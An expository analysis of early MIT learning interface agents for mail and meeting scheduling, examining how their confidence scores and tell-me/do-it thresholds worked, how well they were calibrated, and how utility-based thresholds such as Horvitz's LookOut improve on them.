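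The agent could have corrected its confidence scores by recording each one along with whether the prediction was right. If predictions at around 0.6 turned out right nine times in ten, it could have reported 0.9 instead. The group did something similar for the other agents that an agent consulted. Trust in another agent was supposed to represent the probability that the other agent's prediction would match the user's action. It went up after a right prediction and down after a wrong one, and changed more if the other agent had been confident. The 1993 formula did not correct an agent's confidence in its own predictions this way. Kozierok and Maes planned to let users judge how reliable the scores were from a graph of past confidences and outcomes, and choose their thresholds accordingly.

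## What the tell-me and do-it thresholds did

The user set two thresholds, which the agent compared with its confidence in each prediction. If its confidence was above the tell-me threshold, the agent offered a suggestion. If it was also above the higher do-it threshold, the agent carried out the action without asking first.

Suppose a user sets the tell-me threshold at 0.3 and the do-it threshold at 0.8 for filing mail. David Fleming's message about the hockey pool has a confidence of 0.03, so the agent leaves it alone. If the David folder held a fifth similar message, the confidence would be 0.36 and the agent would suggest that folder. The agent automatically files a message with a confidence of 0.94.

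| Confidence | What the agent did | What the user saw | What the agent stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below tell-me | Made a prediction but held it back | An "unsure" face, with the suggestion available on demand | The action the user took |
| Between the two | Offered a suggestion and waited | A suggestion box under the face | The accepted suggestion, or whatever the user did instead |
| Above do-it | Carried out the action | A "working" face, and a report on request | The action once the user had approved it, or the right action after a correction |

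Keeping the suggestion available below the tell-me threshold was sensible, because a prediction with a low confidence score can still be the best guess. Kozierok and Maes went further and let the meeting agent's user choose to see every prediction, whatever its confidence, which made the tell-me threshold optional. The agent displayed its confidence next to the predicted action and, if the user wanted, the reasons for the prediction.

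When the agent's confidence was above the do-it threshold, the user could only check its work afterwards. The agent logged everything it automated and produced a report on request. According to Maes and Kozierok, a user who disliked an entry could respond with "don't do this action again", and the agent would then store the right action for that situation. They didn't explain how the agent learned what the right action was. The objection alone doesn't identify it, because a user who objects to the filing of a message may have wanted to delete it, answer it or leave it in the inbox.

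### The nine faces

The agent was hardly visible apart from a caricature of a face in the corner of the screen. Maes and Kozierok drew nine versions of the face so that users could tell what the agent was doing "in the blink of an eye". The face looked alert while the agent tracked the user's actions and thoughtful while it computed a suggestion. It then changed to the "unsure", "suggestion" or "working" version, depending on the agent's confidence.

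Other faces showed the agent's reaction to what the user did. It looked gratified if the user accepted a suggestion and surprised if the user did something else. It looked pleased if a prediction it had been unsure about proved right, and confused if it couldn't make sense of what the user was doing.

A user could have adjusted the tell-me threshold from these faces alone. If the agent often looked surprised, it was making too many bad suggestions and the threshold should go up. Frequent pleased faces meant it was holding back good predictions, so the threshold should come down. None of the nine faces showed that an automated action had been wrong, so a user could not adjust the do-it threshold the same way, even though a mistake there usually does more harm.

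The sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote in *Life on the Screen* (1995, excerpted in Elon University's predictions database) that users could watch the agent's face "admitting" that it didn't have enough information. But the agent showed the same unsure face when it had plenty of similar cases that conflicted with each other.

### How users set the thresholds

The thresholds were the user's most direct control over how much the agent did. Scott Berkun interviewed Maes for *Wired* in April 1995. In the passage that Elon University reproduces, she said she hoped agents would make people feel more in control of information overload, and guessed that her mail system would become a product within two years.

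Each action had its own pair of thresholds, so the user could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. Calvin can move a misfiled message back, but he can't undo forwarding a private message to the wrong person. He might set the do-it threshold at 0.8 for filing and 0.95 for deleting. For forwarding, he could set it at 1, which no confidence score can exceed, so the agent would always ask first.

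Setting separate thresholds for each action takes some effort. If every folder counts as a separate action, a user with ten folders who also deletes and forwards mail has 24 thresholds to choose, two for each of twelve actions. In the test on the two students' mail, *Collaborative Interface Agents* used one tell-me threshold of 0.1 for all actions.

The thresholds also didn't affect which action the agent chose. It picked the action with the highest action score, then looked up that action's thresholds. If it predicts with a confidence of 0.9 that Calvin will delete a message, it suggests deletion because 0.9 is below his do-it threshold of 0.95. It doesn't compare this with filing the message, even though filing it by mistake would do little harm. To make that comparison, an agent needs an estimate of how good or bad each outcome would be. Later researchers used such estimates, called utilities,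 to derive thresholds.

Kozierok and Maes proposed that the user could let the meeting agent respond without checking only when its confidence was above the do-it threshold and the meeting was at least a certain time away. The time before the meeting gives the user a chance to read the agent's report and change the response. This limits the harm from a mistake without making the prediction more accurate or requiring anyone to express the harm as a confidence level. But the agent can't answer an invitation for the same afternoon without checking, even if the user is away from the computer and a quick reply would be particularly useful.

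The computer could also choose the thresholds. Maes and Kozierok noted that B. S. Lerner had suggested a similar strategy in a 1992 article on automatically customising structure editors, which treat a program as grammatical units instead of plain text. The user would then not need to understand the confidence scale, but the computer would have to learn or assume how much a wrongly deleted message matters to that user.

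The MIT group let the user set the thresholds and planned to help with a graph of the agent's past predictions. The graph would show the predictions in order along the horizontal axis and their confidence on the vertical axis, with different symbols for right and wrong predictions. The user could then draw two horizontal lines, with the do-it line above nearly all the wrong predictions and the tell-me line where most of the predictions above it were right. Kozierok and Maes drew such lines for one of their simulated users as an illustration.

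With such a record, the user doesn't need calibrated scores. The graph also shows when the agent made each prediction, so the user can ignore the early ones if the scores have changed with experience.

But a separate threshold for each action needs separate evidence, and rare actions supply the least. Fifty predictions divided among several actions might include only ten deletions above the threshold. Even if all ten were correct, that would be weak support for letting the agent delete mail by itself, because an agent that is wrong about 10% of such deletions would still get ten in a row right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

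### Asking other users' agents

An agent whose confidence was too low to make a suggestion could ask other users' agents, which the group called peers. MIT News reported that agents could send these questions through a bulletin board. A peer could reply with a predicted action and a confidence, or it might ignore the request if it had no good prediction, was too busy, or had received little help from the asking agent in the past.

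Because users differ, the agent had to learn which peers were worth asking. It gave each peer a trust value between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each class of situation. One peer might be an excellent guide to mailing-list messages and useless for anything else. The simplest update that rewards right predictions and penalises wrong ones in proportion to the peer's confidence is

new trust = old trust + γ × c, if the peer was right

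new trust = old trust − γ × c, if the peer was wrong

where c is the peer's confidence, γ is a learning rate, and the agent keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a peer with a trust value of 0.5 that makes a wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.41.

This kind of rule doesn't produce the probability that trust was supposed to represent. If a peer always reports the same confidence and is right 60% of the time, the increases outnumber the decreases and its trust rises towards 1, whereas at 40% it falls towards 0. For trust to settle near 0.6 in the first case, the agent would have to move it only part of the way towards 1 after a right prediction and part of the way towards 0 after a wrong one.

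An agent could also test its peers without waiting for new mail, by sending them a past situation and comparing their answers with what its own user had done. The peers couldn't tell such a test from a real request for help.

The agent adopted the highest confidence among the peers that supported the chosen action, however little it trusted them. An invented example with three peers shows the effect on the thresholds:

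| Peer | Trust | Predicted action | Confidence | Trust × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | File | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | File | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.7 | Delete | 0.7 | 0.49 |

Filing wins by 0.58 to 0.49, and the agent adopts B's confidence of 0.9. If it compares 0.9 with its user's do-it threshold of 0.8, it will file the message without asking. Yet the two peers it trusts most disagree about the action, and neither is very confident. If the agent instead divided the winning total by the sum of the three trust values, it would get 0.58/1.7 = 0.34 and would only make a suggestion.

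Disagreement among peers affects the confidence an agent adopts only if it changes the choice of action. Each additional peer that favours the chosen action can raise that confidence but never lower it. An agent that asks many peers will therefore tend to report high confidence, because one overconfident peer in favour of the action is enough to raise it.

If only one peer replies, trust has no effect unless it is 0, because there is only one action to choose and the agent adopts the peer's confidence unchanged. This was the case in the test on the students' mail, where Calvin's agent could ask only Hobbes's agent. Suppose Hobbes's agent predicts deletion for a personal message with a confidence of 0.9, because Hobbes deletes such messages, and Calvin has set his do-it threshold for deletion at 0.8. On its first day, Calvin's agent could then start deleting mail he wants to keep. Under the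 rule above, with a starting trust of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, trust would reach 0 after six such mistakes, and until then the adopted confidence would remain 0.9.

A peer's confidence depends on how clear-cut its own user's past cases are and doesn't measure whether the two users behave alike. The trust value was meant to measure that, but the agent left it out of the final confidence, discarding its only evidence that someone else's habits applied to its own user. This may be acceptable for suggestions, because the user can reject them, but a peer's confidence should not have been enough for the agent to act without asking.

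### What the agent learned from its own actions

The agent got its best evidence when it stayed silent, because it could compare its prediction with a decision the user had made without seeing it. As its confidence rose, the agent intervened more and learned less about what the user would have done alone.

When the agent files a post to the bpm list by itself, it can only observe whether Calvin objects. If he loses interest in the list and would now delete the posts, the agent will keep filing them. Calvin may not notice for months, and until he objects, the agent can't distinguish his silence from approval.

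According to Maes and Kozierok, the agent added a case to its memory after the user had approved the action. They didn't specify whether an automated action counted as approved if the user never read the report of it. If it did, the agent would fill its memory with its own actions. Since it deleted the oldest cases first, these would eventually replace the decisions Calvin had made himself, and the agent's confidence about his habits would be based on its own past actions.

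If the agent required explicit approval, unreviewed actions would never enter its memory. The agent would still drop Calvin's own filings as they aged, so its confidence would eventually fall and it would start asking him again. The questions might annoy him, but his answers would show whether he still wanted the posts.

The confidence formula responds strongly to a correction once there is one. Suppose that the agent remembers dozens of bpm posts, all filed, and all at the same small distance d from the next post. Calvin then corrects the agent once, and the correction is also at distance d. Even if none of the five neighbours is the corrected case, the confidence can be at most

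1 − (d/5) / (d/1) = 0.8

With a do-it threshold of 0.8, the agent would have to ask about the next post. A single objection is therefore enough to stop the automation, but the user has to notice the mistake first.

Suggestions had a different weakness, because the agent stored a careless acceptance as the user's own decision. Suppose a subscription request arrives on the bpm list and the agent finds five equally distant neighbours, three that Calvin filed and two that he deleted. The agent suggests filing the request, with a confidence of 0.33. Calvin normally deletes these requests, but he is in a hurry and accepts.

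When the next request arrives, the new case may replace one of the deletions among the five neighbours, and the confidence is then 0.75. If Calvin's do-it threshold is 0.7, the agent will file this request without first making a suggestion that he could reject, even though its guess was doubtful before his one careless click.

Some suggestions don't even require the user to click. The mail agent listed incoming messages in the order it predicted the user would want to read them, and it treated a different reading order as negative feedback. But many people start at the top of a list, so they would appear to agree with almost any order the agent chose.

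Peers can spread these errors. If Calvin carelessly accepts a wrong suggestion from Hobbes's agent, his agent stores the case and also increases its trust in Hobbes's agent. Calvin's agent may later test other peers on that case and penalise those that give the answer Calvin would have wanted. When another agent asks for help, Calvin's agent can pass on the mistake as one of his habits.

According to University of Waterloo lecture notes on the group's agents, users could browse an agent's knowledge and tell it to forget things, so Calvin could remove a bad case if he found it. But someone who accepts suggestions without reading them is unlikely to search the agent's memory for the bad cases this creates.

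The graph the group planned for choosing thresholds would have both problems. In real use, a carelessly accepted suggestion would count as a correct prediction, and so might an automated action that nobody had checked. The graph would then overstate the agent's accuracy at high confidence, where the user has to set the do-it threshold. The 1993 graphs avoided this because Kozierok and Maes had fixed the simulated users' responses in advance, so the agents couldn't influence them.

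With a small change, the agent could have gathered independent evidence by staying silent on a random one in twenty messages above the do-it threshold and waiting to see what the user did. It could also have marked accepted suggestions in its memory and given them less weight than actions the user chose unprompted.

The random checks would take a while to give a useful result. If Calvin's actions matched the agent's predictions in all of the first sixty checks, he could be fairly sure that its error rate was below 5%, because an agent that was wrong 5% of the time would pass all sixty only about 5% of the time. If one in twenty messages above the threshold were checked, sixty checks would take about 1,200 messages. Calvin would handle sixty of them himself, which is little work for finding out whether the agent is still right about the other 1,140.

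## What the tests showed about the scores

Kozierok and Maes tested the meeting agent on an invented research group of a professor, her director, three graduate students and three undergraduates. They gave each person a timetable and preferred meeting times, and worked out who would need to meet whom and how often. They then wrote a series of meeting requests and decided how each invited person would respond. Most of the characters were based on real people, but several of those people had such similar preferences that the researchers made up a few characters for variety.

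Kozierok and Maes simulated several months of scheduling in a short time. Each agent predicted its user's response to an invitation, then learned from the response the researchers had chosen. The group had eight members, but the results cover only seven agents, and the researchers didn't explain why.

They plotted each agent's predictions on the kind of graph they also planned to show users. They judged that, with experience, mistakes became much rarer, confidence in correct predictions began to rise, and confidence in incorrect ones stayed low. Maes and Kozierok described one representative agent a little more favourably, writing that its confidence in incorrect predictions tended to fall.

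Some simulated users were harder to predict than others. The users of Agents 1 and 2 had the most complex and idiosyncratic habits, and Agent 3's user had the simplest. Agent 7's user had unusual preferences but disliked regular weekly meetings, so the agent received many similar requests and could more easily learn which features mattered. Kozierok and Maes used Agent 1, one of the harder cases, to illustrate how a user might set the thresholds.

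The researchers also asked the agents to agree on a time for a whole-group meeting, about one third and two thirds of the way through. Both times the agents found a slot that everyone could accept. The second slot was inconvenient for two people, but a manual check found none that would have suited everybody better. The strength of each prediction affected the agents' ratings of meeting times, so this is mild evidence that they could rank those times sensibly. But there were only two trials, and a group may find many of its free slots acceptable.

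### Discrimination in the calendar test

The calendar results suggest that the confidence score partly distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones. How well it did so is hard to judge because accuracy and confidence both rose over time, which alone can make a score look informative in a plot of all the predictions.

In an invented example, an agent's first twenty predictions all have a confidence of 0.2, and ten are right. Its next twenty all have a confidence of 0.7, and eighteen are right. Confidence never varies within each period, so it can't separate right predictions from wrong ones there. Across all forty, though, discrimination measured on pairs of right and wrong predictions is 74%, where 50% is chance. That result reflects only the agent's greater experience in the second period, which a user could infer from the date.

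Kozierok and Maes's description suggests that their scores did better than this. If confidence in wrong predictions stayed low throughout, then late mistakes had low confidence when most correct predictions had high confidence, so the scores distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones. But Kozierok and Maes report few late mistakes, so the evidence comes from only a few cases.

The graphs leave out each agent's first five predictions because these were "essentially random". This is reasonable for a test of learning, but less so for a test of the scores. If a user's first four responses are all the same, the formula can give the fifth prediction a confidence of 0.8. A new user would see that score and might well have a tell-me threshold below it.

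The simulated users probably also made the scores look better than real users would have. Kozierok and Maes chose the responses to fit each person's characteristics, so the responses presumably included few accidents or changes of mood. An agent watching such a user makes mistakes mainly because it has seen too few similar cases or because its neighbours conflict, and the confidence formula reflects both problems. Real users also make exceptions for reasons the agent doesn't record.

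Suppose a real user accepts a certain kind of meeting 90% of the time and declines the rest on a whim. The agent has many past cases of this kind, all equally distant from the new one, and considers five of them. About 59% of the time the user accepted all five, and the confidence is 0.8. About 33% of the time the user declined one, and the confidence is 0.75. About 7% of the time the user declined two, and the confidence is 0.33. In all three situations the agent predicts that the user will accept, and it is right 90% of the time. For meetings of this kind, then, the confidence varies but doesn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

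Maes and Kozierok expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the agents down, but thought the results would eventually look similar. That may be right for accuracy, because a majority of neighbours can outvote an occasional exception. It is less clear for confidence, because exceptions raise and lower it even when they are irrelevant to the next decision.

The example thresholds for Agent 1 are even weaker evidence, because Kozierok and Maes drew them on the graph after seeing which predictions were wrong, when it was easy to place a line above nearly all the mistakes. If a user sets the do-it threshold just above the highest of ten wrong predictions, the next wrong one has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above it, even if nothing about the user or the agent changes. A fairer test would have set the thresholds on the first half of the record and counted the mistakes above them in the second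 half.

The two 1993 papers don't show whether the agents' confidence scores were calibrated. They report neither the accuracy for any range of confidence nor the number of wrong predictions above either threshold. Predictions at 0.8 could have been right 60% of the time or every time, and either would fit the results as described. The graphs mark every plotted prediction as right or wrong, so the researchers had the data for a rough check, but they didn't report one.

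### Three days of mail

*Collaborative Interface Agents* describes a test of the Eudora mail agent on real messages from two graduate students, called Calvin and Hobbes, with about 100 messages per student over three days. Hobbes's agent already had considerable experience, while Calvin's started with none. The researchers wanted to show that an agent does better when it can consult another agent than when it learns alone.

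First, Calvin's agent worked alone. Its confidence rose slowly, with many dips, as Calvin dealt with his mail. With a tell-me threshold of 0.1 for every action, it needed about 40 examples before it consistently offered a suggestion. At Calvin's rate of about 33 messages a day, that is a little over a day's mail.

This describes when the confidence stayed above 0.1, which doesn't show that the suggestions had become reliable. A user with a tell-me threshold of 0.3 would probably have waited longer for suggestions. The group treated the rising confidence as a measure of the agent's performance, which assumes that higher confidence goes with better predictions. A test of the scores should check that assumption. The account of the experiment mentions several mistakes at the beginning and several more towards the end, but it doesn't give their number or the agent's confidence in those predictions.

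The group attributed the dips to new behaviour by Calvin. New behaviour could cause a dip in two ways, with opposite implications for the score.

If Calvin receives a kind of message he has never had before, such as the first announcement from a new project, the closest cases the agent remembers will be only loosely similar, and he probably handled them in different ways. The agent's prediction may well be wrong, but its confidence will be low. The score works as intended here because it signals a possible mistake in advance.

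Or Calvin might start to treat a familiar kind of message differently. The agent then has many similar cases that all agree, so it is confident but wrong. Its confidence drops only after it has seen him do something else, which is too late to prevent the first mistake.

The mistakes near the end of the three days reflected a new pattern in Calvin's actions. Low confidence values for these mistakes would be good evidence for the score, and high values would be good evidence against it, so the missing confidence values matter more here than anywhere else in the experiment.

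### Higher confidence from a peer

The group then let Calvin's agent consult Hobbes's agent. With this help, the confidence of Calvin's agent was high from the start and stayed level overall. Every correct suggestion had higher confidence than Calvin's agent had ever reached alone. The group concluded that a new agent could make accurate predictions with high confidence as soon as the user switched it on, and that even an experienced agent could use a peer to fill gaps in its knowledge.

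The rise in confidence is much less impressive than it looks, because Calvin's agent copied the confidence of Hobbes's more experienced agent, whether or not Hobbes's habits were a good guide to Calvin's.

The comparison also covers only the correct suggestions. If consulting Hobbes's agent raised the confidence of the wrong suggestions just as much, a threshold would have become no better, and possibly worse, at separating them from the right ones. To settle this, the group would have had to report the confidence of the wrong suggestions too, with and without the peer.

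Hobbes was a favourable choice of peer because he and Calvin were in the same research group and differed mainly in how they handled personal mail. Hobbes's agent would have looked better the more list mail there was among Calvin's 100 messages, but the account doesn't break the messages down by type.

The result makes it plausible that borrowing from a similar user helps with the slow start. A new agent with no cases can't predict anything, so almost any relevant advice is an improvement. But the experiment gives little evidence of how far a user could rely on the borrowed confidence scores. The group left out its results on trust in several peers for lack of space.

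### Tests with real users

Real users tried both agents. In 1993 Maes and Kozierok were testing the meeting agent on people in their own office and were about to test the mail agent the same way. They planned to observe and interview these users over time.

Neither the 1993 papers nor *Collaborative Interface Agents* reports how often the scores were right for these users. If the office trials produced such figures, they are most likely in Kozierok's 100-page master's thesis from 1993. The group's conference papers show that the scores had some discrimination with simulated users, but they report no test of calibration with simulated or real users.

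### How to check calibration

Checking calibration requires only a log of each prediction's confidence and whether the prediction was right. The check groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The table shows this for 100 invented predictions about Calvin's mail. The example uses only five confidence values to keep the arithmetic simple.

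| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Accuracy rises with confidence at every step, so the score has some discrimination, which is 69% when measured on pairs. But the score is badly calibrated at the low end, where predictions with a confidence of 0.1 are right half the time.

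Suppose Calvin wants to see a suggestion only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. If he reads the confidence as a probability, he will set the tell-me threshold just below 0.8 and see twenty suggestions. The table shows that he could set it just below 0.7 and see forty, and each group of suggestions would still be right at least 80% of the time.

Expected calibration error summarises the last column in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

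ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in group b, and confidence_b is their average confidence. All the groups in the table are the same size, so the ECE is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0)/5 = 0.2. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0.

The result depends on how the predictions are grouped. If half the predictions in a group are overconfident and the other half equally underconfident, the errors cancel and the gap is 0. Narrower groups reduce this problem but contain fewer predictions, so their accuracies are less certain. Even in a group of twenty, an agent that is right 80% of the time would get at least eighteen right about one time in five. Agent 1's graph covers only about fifty predictions, so five equal groups would have had about ten each.

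The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence of prediction i, and y_i is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right prediction at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one at 0.9 adds 0.81.

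The five groups in the table contribute 8.2, 6.6, 5.0, 3.4 and 1.8, from the lowest confidence to the highest. Dividing their total of 25 by the 100 predictions gives a Brier score of 0.25. An agent that reported 0.5 for every prediction would get the same score. An agent that always reported 0.7, the overall accuracy, would score 0.21, which is better.

Suppose the agent reports each group's accuracy instead of its original confidence, for example 0.5 instead of 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 0.3. The Brier score falls to 0.19. The ranking of the predictions hasn't changed, so the improvement of 0.06 comes entirely from better calibration. The new score is 0.02 better than that of the agent that always reports 0.7, and this difference comes from discrimination.

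It is therefore best to report ECE, the Brier score and a measure of discrimination together. The agent that always reports 0.7 has a perfect ECE of 0, yet a user can't set a useful threshold for it. The agent in the table has a worse ECE and Brier score, but Calvin can sensibly delegate mail to it once he has seen the table.

### Why changing habits upset the check

A calibration table shows how accurate past predictions were at each confidence level. It helps with the next prediction only if the same confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy. A change in the user's habits makes the table unreliable at high confidence, where errors do the most harm.

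Suppose Calvin has always filed posts to the bpm list, then loses interest and starts deleting them. All the earlier posts are at the same small distance from each new one, and the closest case with a different action is four times as far away. Assume also that the agent prefers the most recent of equally close cases and learns each time what Calvin wanted. The confidence formula then gives the following values.

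| Post after the change | Filed / deleted among the five neighbours | Prediction | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 0 | File | 0.95 | Wrong |
| 2 | 4 / 1 | File | 0.75 | Wrong |
| 3 | 3 / 2 | File | 0.33 | Wrong |
| 4 | 2 / 3 | Delete | 0.33 | Right |
| 5 | 1 / 4 | Delete | 0.75 | Right |
| 6 | 0 / 5 | Delete | 0.80 | Right |

The agent adapts quickly and gets only three posts wrong. But its most confident prediction in the table is its first mistake, and its first correct prediction after the change has a confidence of only 0.33. Across these six posts, higher confidence goes, if anything, with wrong predictions. From the record before the change, Calvin would have seen that predictions about bpm posts at 0.95 were always right, and would have had good reason to let the agent file the next one by itself.

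Using only recent predictions would make the table more up to date but less precise. At about 33 messages a day, with a fifth of the predictions in the highest group, collecting 100 predictions for that group would take about fifteen days. If Calvin changes a habit every week or two, a table covering that period will always mix old habits with new ones. If he keeps only the last three days, the group will contain about twenty predictions.

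Learning causes a similar problem even if the user never changes. A confidence of 0.8 from four remembered cases that happen to agree is much weaker evidence than 0.8 from a memory of several hundred. A table that includes the agent's first weeks will therefore understate how accurate it is now. An unnoticed change in the user's habits makes the table too optimistic, and Calvin can't assume that the two errors will cancel.

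He can limit the damage by checking calibration separately for each kind of message. Personal mail may still be predictable when the bpm posts are not, and an average over both would hide this. But each separate table has less data, so the agent would take even longer to detect that one was out of date.

### Evidence from similar agents

The mail agent Magi, from the University of Aberdeen, had two thresholds much like Maxims's. It treated predictions below a "predictive threshold" as invalid and did not store them to show the user. A higher "confidence threshold", separate for each type of action as at MIT, determined which predicted actions Magi could carry out without confirmation.

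Payne and colleagues calculated confidence ratings differently for their two learning methods. The rule-learning version broke each message into many small examples, which could trigger rules for different mailboxes. The agent counted the rules triggered for each mailbox and calculated its rating from these totals. The nearest-neighbour version produced a rating while comparing the message with stored ones.

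Magi's prediction browser would have provided good data on these ratings. It marked the actions rated high enough for the agent to carry out, and the user could reject any of these or confirm an action with a low rating. Each decision would have paired a rating with the user's judgment, and these pairs are enough to build a calibration table. Payne and colleagues suggested using this feedback to adjust the thresholds, but they hadn't implemented it.

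Their published results compare the learning methods' accuracy, both on average and on particular mailboxes, but don't compare the accuracy of predictions with high and low ratings. They referred readers to Payne and Edwards's longer paper, *Interface Agents that Learn* (1997), for the full evaluation. Its abstract describes a comparison of two learning techniques for filtering mail but doesn't mention the ratings.

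The method with the highest average accuracy may not be the best one for an agent that uses thresholds. For example, one method might be right on 65 of 100 messages but give all 100 the same rating. Another might be right on only 55, but be correct on all of the 40 it rates highest. The user could safely delegate those 40 messages to the second method but none to the first.

CAP, the calendar assistant from Carnegie Mellon University, is the closest comparison for the meeting agent. It predicted meeting details such as location, length and day of the week, using a decision tree and a neural network that competed with each other. Kozierok and Maes cited early results in which learning assistants of this kind often did better than hand-coded ones. They counted their agent's confidence score as an advantage over CAP, but they didn't compare either system's accuracy at different levels of confidence,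 so they didn't show how reliable the score was.

*Polite Personal Agents* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) later tested the use of confidence more directly. It compared the usual confidence-based method of deciding how to help with a method that learned from context how each user wanted the agent to behave. In calendar management, the new method chose the right kind of assistance more often on average. The confidence scores may still have been well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated score only estimates whether a prediction is right, and a busy user may not want to hear a correct suggestion.

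## Setting thresholds by cost, context and the value of asking

Calvin set a higher do-it threshold for deleting mail than for filing it because a wrong deletion does more harm. In the MIT design, he had to turn that judgement into numbers such as 0.95 and 0.8 himself. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to calculate such thresholds from the value of each possible outcome to the user.

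Horvitz used the method in LookOut, an assistant for the mail and calendar program Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was in a middle range, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. If it was high, LookOut looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct before saving. When it couldn't identify an exact time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month. Even a wrong guess tended to leave the user near the right place in the calendar, so mistakes did little harm.

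### Thresholds from utilities

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. To choose between acting and doing nothing, an agent needs four of them, because the user may or may not want the action and the agent may or may not take it. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are

acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

doing nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

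Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which the agent should act:

p* = loss / (loss + gain)

The loss is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it. The gain is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), the benefit of acting when the user does want it. Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer comes from the same kind of comparison.

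Asking is a third option with two utilities of its own. The formula gives the threshold between any two options, with the bolder one in place of acting and the more cautious one in place of doing nothing. Suppose that filing a mailing-list post has these invented utilities for Calvin:

| Option | Calvin wants the action | Calvin doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

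Between doing nothing and asking, the loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the gain is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. Between asking and acting, the loss is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and the gain is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The agent should do nothing below 0.44, ask between 0.44 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. These are tell-me and do-it thresholds, but calculated from the losses and gains.

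If the action is instead a deletion that Calvin can't undo, suppose an unwanted one is worth −2 rather than 0. When the deletion is unwanted, the loss from acting instead of asking is then 2.6, and the upper threshold rises to 2.6/2.8 = 0.93. The lower threshold stays at 0.44, because the choice between asking and doing nothing doesn't involve the deletion. Horvitz kept utilities between 0 and 1, but only the relative sizes of the differences matter, so rescaling these numbers to that range wouldn't change either threshold.

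The utilities can change from moment to moment. In one of Horvitz's examples, the user is deep in another task, so an unwanted calendar window is worse than usual and the threshold for acting rises. In another, the screen is large, so the window is less likely to cover anything important and the threshold falls. A rushed user loses more when the agent fails to help. If doing nothing about a wanted action is worth 0 to such a user instead of 0.3, the lower threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.33, so the agent asks more readily.

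*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies the same rule to coding assistants. It suggests estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signs such as idle time, editing pace and recently dismissed suggestions. Programmers then don't have to specify this themselves, but a pause in typing can mean they are either free or thinking hard.

### What a hand-picked threshold implies

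LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace these or set the two thresholds directly, as at MIT. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold chosen by hand still implies a view about the utilities. The ratio of loss to gain is p*/(1 − p*), where the loss is the harm of an unwanted action compared with asking, and the gain is the benefit of skipping an unnecessary question. A do-it threshold of 0.8 implies a ratio of 4, and 0.95 implies a ratio of 19. If a skipped question is worth the same to Calvin in both cases, his settings imply that a wrong deletion is almost five times as harmful as a wrong filing. He may well agree, but the difference is hard to see from the thresholds themselves.

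*Making Agents Less Annoying* describes an even simpler control in Lumière, the earlier research project from which Microsoft derived the Office paperclip. A "volume control" in the assistance window changed the probability threshold for offering help. Someone who finds the offers too frequent can turn such a control down without understanding the scale, but a single control can't set different thresholds for deleting and filing.

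Utilities also let an agent compare different actions, which the MIT agent didn't do. Suppose that Calvin would delete a certain message with probability 0.9 and file it with probability 0.1. A right deletion is worth 1 and a wrong one −10. Filing is worth 1 if he wanted that, and 0.85 if he would have deleted the message, since an extra message in a folder does little harm. Asking about the deletion is worth 0.8 if he says yes and 0.6 if he says no. The expected utilities are

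delete: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.10

ask: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78

file: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.87

The agent should file the message, even though Calvin would probably have deleted it. An agent that first picks the most likely action and then looks up its thresholds can never make this choice.

Setting utilities for each action can require more numbers than setting thresholds directly. Calvin's twelve actions needed 24 thresholds, but they could need 72 utilities, with two for each of three options per action. Many actions could share defaults, but someone would have to choose defaults that suit most people, which is awkward for an agent meant to adapt to one person.

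A high enough probability can also outweigh any finite penalty. If forwarding a private message to the wrong person has a utility of −100 and the other utilities in the table stay the same, the upper threshold is 0.998, so an agent that puts its probability of being right at 0.999 will forward the message without asking. Calvin may want to ban this outright, as he could under the MIT scheme with a do-it threshold of 1. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares the utilities of staying silent, asking, assisting and acting in much the same way as Horvitz, but treats permission separately so that a large benefit can't make up for a lack of permission. This seems right for the few actions a user would never delegate.

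### Why the rule needs a probability

The calculated thresholds are correct only if p is the probability that the user wants the action, and the MIT confidence score was not a probability of that kind. For the hockey message, where two folders were nearly tied, a probability of about 0.5 for each folder would justify asking. An agent that compared the MIT score of 0.03 with the threshold of 0.44 would stay silent.

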